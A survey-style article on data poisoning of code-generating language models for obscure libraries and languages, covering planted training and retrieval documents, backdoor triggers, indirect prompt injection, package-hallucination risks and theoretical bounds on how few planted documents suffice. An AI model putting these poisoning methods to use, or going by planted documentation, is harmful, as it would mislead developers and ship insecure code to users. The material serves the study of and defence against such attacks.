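# Data Poisoning of Code-Generating Language Models in Thinly Documented Technical Fields

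## What data poisoning is and what makes a technical subject low-resource

Data poisoning means placing false or harmful material where a machine-learning model will learn from it or read it, to change what the model produces. Large language models that write computer code learn from public source code, manuals, tutorials and forum posts, most of it gathered from the web, and many also look up documents while they work. Anyone can publish a web page or a code repository, so some of this material may come from people who want the generated code to be wrong.

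A few false pages can make up a much larger share of the public text on an obscure subject than on a popular one. A little-used library (a package of ready-made code that programmers call from their own programs) may have only a few dozen public pages about it, so someone who adds a few dozen more has written about half of what exists. Whether those pages would have half the influence over a model's answers, or much more or less, is an empirical question.

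### How a code model gets its knowledge

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text and code. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage for a coding model from the software company JetBrains. The model was pretrained on about 10.6 trillion tokens from public repositories, web pages, mathematical texts and a good deal of synthetic material. Code made up 23 percent of the mix in the first phase and 59 percent in the last. The model went through the raw code three times, so it would have trained three times on any file planted there.

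The JetBrains team first filtered this material by line length, proportion of comments and whether the code parsed. They also graded web pages with quality classifiers and dropped near-duplicate code files. Such filters are good at removing junk, but they would not catch a tidy, well-written page that gives the wrong default value for a parameter.

According to the summary in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), the training recipe for Qwen3-Coder-Next includes 600 billion tokens of code from whole repositories in 370 programming languages. Dedicated documentation is usually a very small part of such collections. In the training data that *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes, the documentation set holds 1.6 billion of 913 billion tokens, under 0.2 percent, although the team also kept a large set of Markdown files because they expected them to contain documentation.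 They built the documentation set starting from lists of the most popular libraries. They scanned source code, notebooks and discussion threads for malware, but not the documentation.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Mellum 2 was fine-tuned on sample conversations, coding tasks and records of software agents at work, followed by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A few examples can have a large effect. In early runs, the model kept introducing itself as an assistant developed by Google, though the team had used no Google model to generate data. The team added a small set of dialogues with the right name, repeated three times, so that the model would reliably call itself Mellum 2.

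Retrieval happens later, when somebody asks a question. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A developer builds a database of documents, for instance one page for each function in a library. When a question arrives, a program called a retriever scores every document by its similarity to the question and keeps the *k* highest-scoring ones. It adds them to the prompt beside the question, and the model writes its answer from both. The model itself does not change. The score measures how closely a page resembles the question, not whether the page is correct.

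The number of retrieved pages, *k*, can be very small. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Across Programming Language Silos*, set it at three because their models could take in only a limited amount of text. One planted page would then be a third of what is retrieved, however large the database. Retrieval matters most for obscure subjects. *DeepGroundRepair* (2026), summarizing earlier work, notes that retrieved documentation helps particularly with less commonly used libraries.

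### Where planted text enters and how long it lasts

Text planted before pretraining lasts longest. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, so anyone who acquires one of those domains can change what later users download. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, describe a similar weakness in Wikipedia, which periodically releases copies of its content. A false edit that is live when the copy is made stays in the copy, even if an editor reverts it soon afterwards. Earlier work that they cite conservatively estimated that 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia is vulnerable to this.

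Correcting a false page does not change a model that has already trained on it. Further training might undo the damage, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them planted, and then gave the models the usual later training for helpfulness and safety. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect, all but the one meant to switch off safety training. The models were small and the planted text imitated chat logs, so the result is only indirect evidence about false manual pages.

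Fine-tuning data is harder for attackers to reach because companies often check it by hand. It is still exposed, because developers may collect instructions and feedback from large numbers of people, as NIST notes. Anything planted there lasts as long as the model does, and perhaps as long as the models that others build on it. Developers also update finished models with newly collected text, which is called continual pretraining, and each update could add planted pages to the training data.

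A retrieval database is quicker to poison and to clean than training data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes attacks that add a very small number of entries to the database and require no training. A poisoned document affects answers only while it is in the database and ranks high enough for the retriever to pick it, so once the operator deletes it, the next answer is free of it. Agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools, are an exception because they sometimes keep notes. *Trojan Horse* (2026) lists attacks on agents' short-term, long-term and shared memory, and a false statement copied into long-term memory can remain after the source page is deleted. Code that a developer writes from a false page and then publishes can also end up in a later training set.

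### Four things that are easy to confuse

Researchers do not agree on what counts as poisoning. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that some researchers use the term only for tampering with training data, while others include tampering with the training procedure. They call tampering with the procedure "model poisoning" and treat it separately. Their review leaves out attacks on retrieval because they count only attacks on training. For code models, a definition that covers both training and retrieval is more practical, since the same false page about a library can be used to attack either one.

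A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. In one attack by Zhang and colleagues, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. The attack success rate, meaning the share of test prompts on which the model does what the planted data taught, reached 100 percent in some models. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones on the same measure. A developer who runs ordinary tests and does not know the trigger would probably see nothing wrong.

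A false belief needs no trigger. Once a model has learned something untrue about a subject, everyone who asks about that subject is exposed to it. "Belief" here is shorthand for a learned preference for one answer over another. Zhang and colleagues call this belief manipulation, and one of their examples is a model that ranks California above Texas in area. For a library, the equivalent would be a function that does not exist, or an insecure setting described as the recommended one. This is the more natural threat on thinly documented subjects because the attacker does not have to get special wording into the user's question. It is also easier to notice, at least for someone who knows the right answer, but there may be few such people for an obscure library.

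Hiding instructions in a document is a different kind of attack, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The document contains a command addressed to the model, and the model carries it out as though the user had given it. NIST attributes the problem to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. If engineers managed to separate the two, hidden commands would no longer work, but a false default value could still mislead the model, because a model that reads documentation is supposed to rely on what it finds there.

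Documentation can also be wrong without anyone intending harm, as when a library changes and old tutorials stay online. Chen and colleagues listed ordinary faults in reference pages, such as missing sections and wrong function names, and found that models could sometimes work around mild ones using context or what they had learned in training. Honest errors can agree with each other, though they are often more scattered than planted ones. Forty tutorials written for version 1 of a library, for example, will all be wrong about version 2 in the same way, so the model's output alone may not reveal whether there was an attacker.

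### Counting documents on the subject

Scarcity is usually discussed in terms of programming languages. *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation...* (Joel, Wu and Fard, 2024) defines a low-resource language as one with little material online and correspondingly little in training sets. It counts Rust, which has 3.5 million developers, as low-resource. The Stack v2, the code collection used to train StarCoder 2, has 2.2 million Rust files, which is far fewer than Python's 57 million but still too many for a handful of planted pages to outweigh.

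For poisoning, a finer unit is more useful. A low-resource domain is a language, library, interface or tool with few public documents and code examples. The size of the whole training corpus does not matter, because a library with ten documents still has ten after a trillion tokens about other things are added. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach by counting how often individual functions of the Amazon and Microsoft cloud services occur in The Stack v2. It calls a function low-frequency at 0 to 10 occurrences, medium at 11 to 100 and high at 101 or more. All its tasks are in Python, yet the models tested failed far more often on the rare functions.

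The amount of public code that uses a Python library varies widely between libraries. Chen and colleagues searched GitHub, the largest public host of code, and found 13.8 million files that import NumPy, a library for numerical work, and 5.3 million that import pandas, a library for data tables. They found 42,800 for Polars, a newer alternative to pandas, and 14,800 for the database tool Ibis. Explanatory documents are scarcer than code files. In the databases that Chen and colleagues built from official documentation, each function had one page, usually with a single example. A library can therefore look well covered even though the function a user asks about has only one authoritative page.

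A small vendor's interface is likely to have less public material. The vendor may publish one manual, and most of the code that uses the product sits in customers' private repositories. A new language can also be low-resource because the training data was collected before its release. The code in The Stack v2 comes from a snapshot of September 2023, so it includes no files in a language released the following month, even if that language later became popular.

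Engineers use hardware description languages such as Verilog to specify circuits. Joel and colleagues name Verilog among the languages with scarce data, and note that general code collections poorly represent the syntax and meaning of specialised languages. A model working with an unfamiliar Python library can still draw on its training data for Python itself, but it has less relevant training data to draw on when writing Verilog.

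Counts like these describe a dataset and only roughly describe the web. *StarCoder* (2023) reports 39,194 files in the statistical language R after removal of duplicates, while The Stack v2, released a year later, has more than 5 million. The difference reflects changes in method more than growth in R code. The Stack v2 drew on a different archive, included unlicensed code and identified languages with a classifier instead of by file extension.

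### Data voids

Research on search engines calls subjects like these data voids. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses the term for search terms on which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Its example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly machine-made entries from weather, property and directory services. A few new pages and a little search optimisation could have reached that first page fairly easily, and fewer than 3 percent of Bing queries led anyone to the second. A retriever that keeps only the top *k* documents has an even sharper cut-off, because it discards everything ranked below them.

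Some data voids open suddenly. After a shooting in the little-known town of Sutherland Springs in 2017, many people searched for its name, and manipulators' content reached them before reliable reporting did. A library that becomes popular overnight is in a similar position for a while. Other voids involve no manipulator and reflect what people happened to publish, as outdated tutorials do. Golebiewski and boyd doubted that removing bad pages would help much, because new ones can fill the same gap unless someone writes good pages.

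Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, applies the idea of data voids to chatbots, arguing that a few unreliable sources can disproportionately shape answers on news topics with little coverage. Her employer, NewsGuard, sells a product meant to counter this, and her cases are political claims. Unlike those claims, code can be tested by running it. A wrong function name usually fails at once, though an insecure setting may run without error.

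### Two invented libraries and the central question

In a hypothetical example, a popular Python library called Widelib has 40,000 genuine documents, meaning honest pages and code examples about it, and an obscure one called Thinlib has 40. An attacker plants 40 false documents about each library in a training set of one billion documents.

| | Widelib | Thinlib |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine documents | 40,000 | 40 |
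| Dose (number of planted documents) | 40 | 40 |
| Poisoning rate (planted share of the whole training set) | 0.000004% | 0.000004% |
| Planted share of documents on the library | 0.1% | 50% |

The attacker's power may depend on the poisoning rate, on the dose, or on the dose relative to the number of genuine documents on the same subject. If it depends on the rate, Thinlib is no easier a target than Widelib, and a developer can halve the danger to both by doubling the training set with unrelated text. If it depends on the dose, the two libraries are still equally exposed, but the extra text does nothing. Thinlib is more exposed than Widelib only if the attacker's power depends on the relative dose. In that case, an attacker would have to plant 40,000 documents about Widelib to gain the same power as over Thinlib.

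Zhang and colleagues framed their attacks as rates. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) concluded that poisoning takes a near-constant number of samples, which favours the dose. The relative dose has had less direct attention. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, come close. They gave Qwen2.5 models continual pretraining on nothing but statements about 52 general-knowledge facts, and varied the proportion of false ones. For each fact they compared the log-probability of the true answer with that of the false one,

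log *p*(true answer | question) − log *p*(false answer | question),

and counted the model as poisoned on that fact when the difference was negative. They also sorted the answers the models actually gave. With 10 percent false statements, the poisoned share was 5 to 9 percent. At 50 percent, Thinlib's figure, it was 27 to 33 percent, and at 90 percent or more it passed 55.

That result is consistent with an effect of the relative dose but does not isolate it. The training run had a fixed length, so going from 10 to 50 percent false also multiplied the number of false statements by five, and the dose and both shares rose together. The models' original pretraining had also covered these facts, whereas it may have included little about Thinlib. Well-known facts shifted more than specialised ones, the reverse of what one would expect if obscurity itself made a subject vulnerable. A cleaner test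 would keep the corpus size and the dose fixed and change only the number of genuine documents.

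## Benchmarks: how models perform on rare libraries and languages

In benchmarks of rare libraries and languages, researchers give a model programming tasks, check the code it writes, and compare its scores on well-documented subjects with its scores on obscure ones. These tests involve no attacker, but they matter for poisoning because the scores indicate how much correct information the model has already learned, which a false document would have to counteract. If a model cannot write correct Thinlib code, for example, it has probably learned very little from the 40 genuine documents.

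### Rare functions in a common language

The function counts that Jain and colleagues made in The Stack v2 are part of CloudAPIBench, a benchmark they released in July 2024. It appears to be the first benchmark to relate a code model's errors to such counts. Each of its 622 short tasks gives the model some import lines, a few variables and a comment describing what the next call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service should do. The model then writes the call. The team counted the call as valid if a dummy function that takes the same arguments as the real one accepted it. This test catches a wrong function name or a missing argument, but it would accept an insecure value in the right place.

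The table gives the percentage of valid calls for four of the twelve models, by how often the function occurs.

| Model | 101 or more occurrences | 11 to 100 | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 78.7 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2 | 70.0 | 34.8 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8 | 57.3 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.0 | 22.7 | 5.2 |

The smallest model scored 15 points below GPT-4o on common functions and 56 points below it on moderately common ones, which suggests that larger models need fewer examples to learn a function. Even GPT-4o failed on most of the rare functions.

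For models trained on other data, the counts are only a proxy for frequency in training, and OpenAI has not published what GPT-4o was trained on. Some rare functions were also new, so a model may have had no chance to see them. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher in every band. The scores are better evidence that frequency matters than of how large the gap is today.

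Jain and colleagues also tested whether documentation helps. The model drafted a call, a retriever looked up functions with similar names, and the model tried again with the retrieved text in its prompt. When the retriever always supplied the right page and the text listed the function's required and optional arguments, StarCoder2-3B's share of valid calls rose from 41.8 to 86.8 percent. A prose description without the arguments raised it only to 53.2 percent.

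Real retrievers make mistakes, so the team also tested one that included the right page only half the time. GPT-4o still improved on rare functions, from 38.6 to 47.9 percent, but fell from 93.7 to 54.6 percent on common ones. The wrong pages were genuine documentation for other functions, yet they caused the model to make mistakes on calls it had usually got right without retrieval.

The remedy was to retrieve documentation only when the drafted function did not exist in the index or when the model gave its name a low probability. GPT-4o then retrieved documentation for 3 percent of common functions and 51 percent of rare ones, and scored 94.2 percent on the common functions and 55.4 percent on the rare ones. This is sensible engineering, but it has a security drawback because the model uses retrieved pages mostly on subjects where a planted page would have the fewest competitors.

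### Languages with almost no training data

A rare Amazon function is still a Python function, and models write Python well. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, removed that advantage by testing models on two young languages, Gleam and MoonBit. In July 2025 GitHub held about 2,900 Gleam repositories and 400 MoonBit ones, against 21.5 million for Python. Only 560 of the Gleam repositories and 7 of the MoonBit ones existed before March 2024, the latest training cut-off published for any of the models.

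The team translated three sets of function-writing tasks into these languages and ran each model's code against tests. On the 227 hardest tasks, four models passed 59 to 89 percent in Python and Java and 27 to 84 percent in five less common languages, including R, Lua and Racket. In Gleam and MoonBit they passed at most about 1 percent. They did better on easy tasks, passing up to 20 percent, partly because some answers, such as a function that returns the volume of a cube, look the same in many languages.

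Most of the failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, about two-thirds for GPT-4o and a larger share for the other models. A developer would notice these at once because the code does not compile, so a model's ignorance of a language is fairly safe by itself.

The next table shows what raised the pass rate of one open model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, on the hardest tasks, in percent.

| Help given | Gleam | MoonBit |
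|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Five similar code examples in the prompt | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Retrieved documentation | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuning on documented functions | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| Further pretraining on code and manuals | 12.5 | 25.9 |
| Further pretraining plus instruction transfer | 26.1 | 32.6 |

Further pretraining starts from a "base" model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions. The team added this ability through instruction transfer. They subtracted the base model's weights from those of its instruction-following version and added the difference to the newly trained model.

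The MoonBit training text came to 13.7 million tokens from 262 repositories, little more than a millionth of the length of Mellum 2's pretraining data. Together with instruction transfer, it raised the model's share of correct answers from almost none to a third. But the model trained on this text alone, in five passes. The result shows how much a model can learn from a small corpus by itself, but little about what it would learn from the same text mixed into trillions of other tokens.

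Pharo, a language modelled on Smalltalk, has about 2,000 public repositories. In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, Kier, Zaitsev and colleagues (2026) removed fragments from 211 worked solutions, had models fill the gaps, and ran the tests. On the larger of their two task sets, further pretraining and fine-tuning on Pharo code raised Qwen2.5 Coder 7B's score from 71 to 89 percent when the gap was a complete unit of syntax, and from 45 to 53 percent when it began at a random point. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger general model, scored 95 and 52 percent without special training. Filling a gap is easier than writing a function, so these scores are not comparable with those for Gleam. The tasks in that set also come from a well-known Python benchmark, which may have helped the models. Still, a large model can evidently learn much of a language from a small amount of public material.

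Documentation seems to help less with a rare language than with a rare function. *Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (2025) reports that access to tools helped most in low-resource languages, while retrieval worked better for common ones. Giagnorio and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 Coder a hand-checked manual covering everything the tasks required. The model passed 1.8 percent of the hardest tasks in Gleam and 6.6 percent in MoonBit. A page is a poor way to teach a grammar, but it can supply a single detail, such as a false default value, to a model that already knows the language.

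### Invented packages

Models sometimes invent packages. These are the extreme case of scarcity, because a package that does not exist has no genuine documentation. They are also a security risk, because anyone can register an invented name and publish malware under it. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024; USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

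Many of the invented names recurred, so they were not random errors. According to the security company Socket, the team reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each. *Package Hallucinations* (2025), the team's own shorter account, reports that about 45 percent of the names came back every time and about 60 percent at least once. An attacker can predict the names that come back every time.

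Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they named did not exist, roughly the level of the commercial models of 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer an outlier at 4.8 percent, which was higher than the rates of the two Claude models but close to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. All five models invented 104 names in common. Churilov's unconfirmed hypothesis is that several companies' models learn informal package names from tutorials and posts, which would be a kind of accidental poisoning.

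Models, at least small ones, invent packages more often in less common languages. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, had eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters recommend packages. On average, about 22 percent of the recommended packages did not exist in Python, 23 percent in JavaScript, 35 percent in Ruby and 38 percent in Rust. Larger models in the same family had rates 18 to 20 points lower. Retrieval from the package registry cut the rate by about 25 points in Rust but raised it by 13 in JavaScript.

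Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, found no such benefit from size. Across six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, 22 percent of the Rust packages in the generated code were not on their list, and a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters did about as well as one with 32 billion. But 45 percent of these unlisted packages were parts of Rust's standard library that the code treated as separate packages. Five of the ten most frequent names are standard types with a stray "t" in front, which looks more like a text-processing fault than a model's error.

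Similar problems affect other counts of invented package names. Djire and colleagues calculate that treating Python's standard modules as inventions adds 7.6 percentage points to the rate under ordinary settings. Churilov's rates fell by about a fifth after he checked names against the live registries and stopped counting correct import names as errors. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. A classifier flagged 21.7 percent of their package names as invented, but only half of those were missing from the Python registry.

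Evidence on how a package's age affects model performance is indirect. Spracklen and colleagues collected popular programming questions from 2023 and from earlier years separately. In Churilov's replication, the set that appears to hold the recent questions produced 3.1 percent invented packages, compared with 2.3 percent for the older set, and the rate was higher for the recent set in all five models. These models had probably trained on plenty of text from 2023, so a simple cut-off date does not explain the difference, but having fewer documents on newer subjects might. However, a recent question can be about an old package. Many of the prompts in these studies also derive from popular packages, so the results may understate the problem for obscure ones.

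### From missing knowledge to false belief

Low scores show where a model lacks knowledge of its own, but not that it would follow a planted document. A model that cannot call a Thinlib function correctly might use a false version of it after reading one page, or it might keep guessing based on what it learned from other libraries.

Some findings do suggest that models accept the text they are given too readily. GPT-4o's losses on common functions show that retrieved text can outweigh what a model learned in training. Djire and colleagues also put made-up package names into their prompts, and the share of invented packages rose by up to 45 percentage points, reaching 81 to 95 percent in Ruby. But those models were small, and the false names came from the user's request, which a model is normally meant to follow. The experiment did not test how a model treats a document that competes with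 other documents.

What a model learns from common languages may partly protect it against poisoning in rare ones. Lua has about half as many repositories as R, yet the models that Giagnorio and colleagues tested scored higher in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons, perhaps because Lua resembles Python more closely. A planted page that contradicted ordinary programming logic would have to compete with what the model had learned from other languages. This protection is weaker for a language like Pharo, where even conditionals and loops are method calls. Carry-over from other languages also causes mistakes. Zheng and colleagues found that 39 percent of the invented Rust packages they saw more than ten times, excluding confusions with the standard library, had names from other languages or platforms. A model also cannot infer from general knowledge of Python what a Thinlib parameter is called or whether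 its default setting is secure, and a planted page could misstate either one.

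## Theory: why a few examples weigh more when there are few in all

### Frequency matching

A planted page that misstates a Thinlib default competes with the genuine pages that state it correctly. The simplest model of this competition is frequency matching, the baseline in which a model gives each answer the probability with which it occurred in training. If *g* genuine documents give the true answer to a question and *k* planted ones all give the same false answer, the model gives the false answer with probability

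*k* / (*g* + *k*).

The formula follows from how developers train language models. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which adds −log *q* each time the text contains an answer to which the model gave probability *q*. If *q* is the probability of the false answer, the documents on this question add

−*k* log *q* − *g* log(1 − *q*)

to the loss. This sum is smallest when *k*/*q* = *g*/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = *k*/(*g* + *k*). The calculation assumes that the model cannot tell the planted documents from the genuine ones by their style or source, and that nothing else it has learned bears on the question.

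Suppose an attacker plants 20 documents about each library. For Widelib, with 40,000 genuine documents, the false answer's share is 20/40,020, or about 0.05 percent. For Thinlib, with 40 genuine documents, it is 20/60, or about 33 percent. The attacker would need 20,000 documents to reach the same share for Widelib. The size of the whole training set does not appear in the formula, so adding unrelated text protects neither library.

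Strictly, *g* is the number of documents that answer the question, which can be much smaller than the number about the library. If only two of Thinlib's 40 documents mention the default, 20 planted ones raise the false answer to 91 percent. A Widelib function explained in only five documents is also more exposed than Thinlib is on average.

The share of users who get the false default also depends on how the model picks its answers. If it samples according to the probabilities, a third of Thinlib users get the false default. If it always gives the most probable answer, no users get it until the planted documents outnumber the genuine ones, after which all of them do. Trained models don't always match the frequencies in their training data, though Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found that small models came close on most coherent errors,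 which are false rules applied the same way every time.

### Why a learner has to trust single examples

A more cautious learner might ignore anything it had seen only once or twice, in case it was a mistake. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that this caution keeps the learner from getting close to the best possible accuracy when the data has a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that are each rare but together make up much of the total.

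Feldman considers classification, in which a learner assigns a label to each input. The data is a mixture of many groups, such as photographs of different species all labelled "bird", and the learner is not told how common each group is. If a group appears once among *n* training examples, its frequency may be around 1/*n*, in which case memorising its label will probably help with later inputs, or it may be an outlier so rare that the label will almost never be useful again. The learner cannot tell which from one example, so it has to memorise both kinds of label to get the useful ones.

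He measures memorisation by leaving one example out. For a training set *S* that contains an input *x* with label *y*, it is

Pr[model trained on *S* gives *y* for *x*] − Pr[model trained on *S* without this example gives *y* for *x*].

A value near 1 means the model gets the label from that one example and could not have predicted it from the others. The name of a Thinlib parameter is probably such a label.

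Feldman's main theorem gives the price of not memorising. In the version for examples seen once,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong),

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a group, given that it appeared once. He worked this out for a standard long-tailed distribution with 50,000 possible items and 50,000 samples, in which the *i*-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17 percent of the samples appear only once. With ten equally common labels, the best possible learner errs about 15 percent of the time, and one that does not fit the once-seen examples errs about 7 percentage points more often.

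The argument also applies to data that contains mistakes. Memorising an example seen only once is still the best policy as long as its label is more likely to be right than any other label. In a well-covered group, the other examples reveal a wrong label and memorising it can do harm, but a group of one has no other examples to compare it with. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups are statistically indistinguishable during training.

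Feldman was writing about honest mistakes. An attacker who writes most of the pages on a subject makes the most common answer in the data more likely to be false, so the theorem no longer supports memorising it. But a developer who does not know which subjects are under attack cannot reduce memorisation for those subjects alone. Reducing it everywhere would make the model worse on every rare subject, including those nobody has attacked.

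Memorising also doesn't guarantee accuracy on rare facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies a related argument to facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a newly pretrained model to give false answers on at least 20 percent of birthday facts, even if the data contains no errors.

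### Poisoning one small group

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) used a simplified version of Feldman's model to derive a result about attackers. In their version, the data comes from *m* non-overlapping groups, each with its own share of the total, and every input has one of two labels. The learner knows which group each input belongs to. It is "locally dependent" if its answer for a group depends only on the labels of training examples from that group. A locally dependent learner would answer questions about Thinlib from Thinlib documents alone.

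They proved that no such learner can protect all its groups if it gives each group the label that fits most of its examples. With *N* training examples, an attacker needs at most *N*/*m* planted examples to make the learner more likely than not to change its answer for some group.

The proof uses the smallest of the *m* groups, which has at most *N*/*m* examples. The attacker adds a copy of every example in that group with its label reversed. The learner then has two equally large sets of examples that contradict each other, and nothing in the data shows which is the original. No rule for choosing between them does better on average than a coin toss, and one more false example gives the attacker a majority.

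Real groups differ in size, so the smallest is often much smaller than *N*/*m*. In the team's example, the training set has 1,000 points in five groups, and the smallest group holds 1 percent of them. The simple argument gives an upper bound of 200 planted points, but 20 are enough with a probability above 99 percent. The corresponding number is 41 documents for Thinlib, one more than the genuine total, and 40,001 for Widelib.

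The team also attacked real classifiers by adding examples with false labels to one group at a time. The next table shows the average loss of accuracy in the five worst-hit groups, in percentage points, for each ratio of planted to genuine examples in the group. The team used BERT, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

| Task and model | Half as many | Equal number | Twice as many |
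|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, large image network | 29 | 62 | 63 |
| Film reviews, BERT with all layers trained | 4 | 13 | 30 |
| Film reviews, BERT with only the last layers trained | 1 | 3 | 6 |

A learner that followed the majority would lose no accuracy in the first column and all of it in the last. The real models started to fail earlier, but no group fell to 0 percent accuracy even with twice as many planted examples as genuine ones. As Jagielski and colleagues point out, this means the classifiers were not making decisions for whole groups at once. BERT was much harder to poison than the image network, though training all its layers made it more vulnerable. Attacks generally worked better on larger models, and the team suggests that these models may learn boundaries more specific to each group. If so, the theorem may describe large models better than small ones.

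The impossibility result covers only automatic defences. The team notes that people could detect an attack with carefully labelled test examples if they knew which groups to check. Without such help, a filter can make matters worse. In a small demonstration, the team added 30 false points to a group of 20 genuine ones and applied a defence that discards the points a model fits worst. The defence discarded genuine points and kept the false ones.

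### Why equally small groups differ

If every learner were locally dependent, a group's size would largely determine how hard it was to poison. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, tested this on linear classifiers, which separate two labels with a single flat boundary. For each group, they looked for the smallest set of planted points that made the classifier wrong on at least half of the group. They did this for 12,317 groups in artificial data and 2,736 in a census dataset used to predict income.

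The best predictor of the attack's difficulty was the increase in loss on the clean training data when the team replaced the clean classifier with one that already got the group wrong. A small increase means that a model can be wrong about this group and still be right about nearly everything else, so the rest of the data offers little protection. Neither the group's size alone nor the clean classifier's accuracy on the group correlated significantly with difficulty.

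The number of planted points an attack took varied widely. In one well-separated artificial dataset, the illustrated attacks took planted points equal to 5 to 36 percent of the training set. In the census data, two groups of female clerical workers differed only in relationship status, had similar sizes and were both perfectly classified before the attack, but attacking one took three and a half times as many planted points as attacking the other.

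Group size could still have an effect in language models despite these results. A linear classifier has one boundary for all its groups, so changing its answer for one group often affects others, but a language model with billions of parameters can store an exception for a single library. Rose and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to more complex models. The loss difference probably matters for Thinlib too, though, because a false default value conflicts with almost nothing else in the training data.

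### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a more general rule that relates poisoning to how much data a task requires. For a given test input, let *n* be the smallest number of clean training examples from which the most efficient learner can answer reliably. They conjecture that, with a training set of *N* examples, no defence can tolerate more than *N*/*n* poisoned ones, up to an unspecified constant factor, and that beyond this limit an attacker can reduce the chance of a correct answer to that of a random guess.

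The intuition comes from sampling. If *N*/*n* of the *N* examples are poisoned, a random sample of *n* will contain one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs *n* examples to learn the task therefore cannot be sure that all of them are clean.

Applying this to documentation takes one more step. Let *p* be the share of the training set that deals with a subject, and suppose a learner needs *r* genuine documents on that subject to answer correctly. To collect *r* of them at random, it has to draw about *r*/*p* documents in all, so *n* ≈ *r*/*p*. The tolerable number of poisoned documents is then

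*N*/*n* ≈ *pN*/*r* = *g*/*r*,

because *pN* is the number of genuine documents, *g*. The size of the training set cancels out, as it did under frequency matching. The table works this through for a training set of one billion documents, assuming that a learner needs ten on the subject.

| | Widelib | Thinlib |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine documents (*g*) | 40,000 | 40 |
| Share of the training set (*p*) | 0.004% | 0.000004% |
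| Documents needed to collect ten on the subject (*n*) | 250,000 | 250 million |
| Order of magnitude of the tolerable dose (*g*/*r*) | 4,000 | 4 |

The useful result is the thousandfold ratio between the two libraries. The numbers 4,000 and 4 are not estimates of how many documents an attack would take, because the constant factor is unknown and *r* = 10 is only an assumption. With *r* = 1, Thinlib's tolerance would be around 40, roughly the majority threshold in the theorem on small groups. A larger *r* means each genuine document is weaker evidence for the right answer, so fewer planted documents are needed to cancel it.

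Wang and colleagues proved the rule in three settings and conjectured that it holds in the rest. The closest of the three to Thinlib has *m* unrelated inputs, each with its own label, and a learner can learn a label only by seeing it. The learner then needs on the order of *m* clean examples to answer a given question, and poisoning about 1/*m* of the training set defeats any defence. Arbitrary facts such as parameter names are much like these labels. The other two settings are matching *k* ready-made clusters to *k* labels, and classifying points scattered evenly around the centre of each class.

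They also gave a more general argument for why the two quantities should be inversely related. It compares two possible worlds that differ only in Thinlib's true default, so that their training sets differ in a share δ of the documents. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ documents to tell which world it is in. An attacker who can change about δ*N* documents can make a training set from one world look exactly like one from the other. The smaller the share of text that depends on the answer, the more data the learner needs and the less the attacker has to change.

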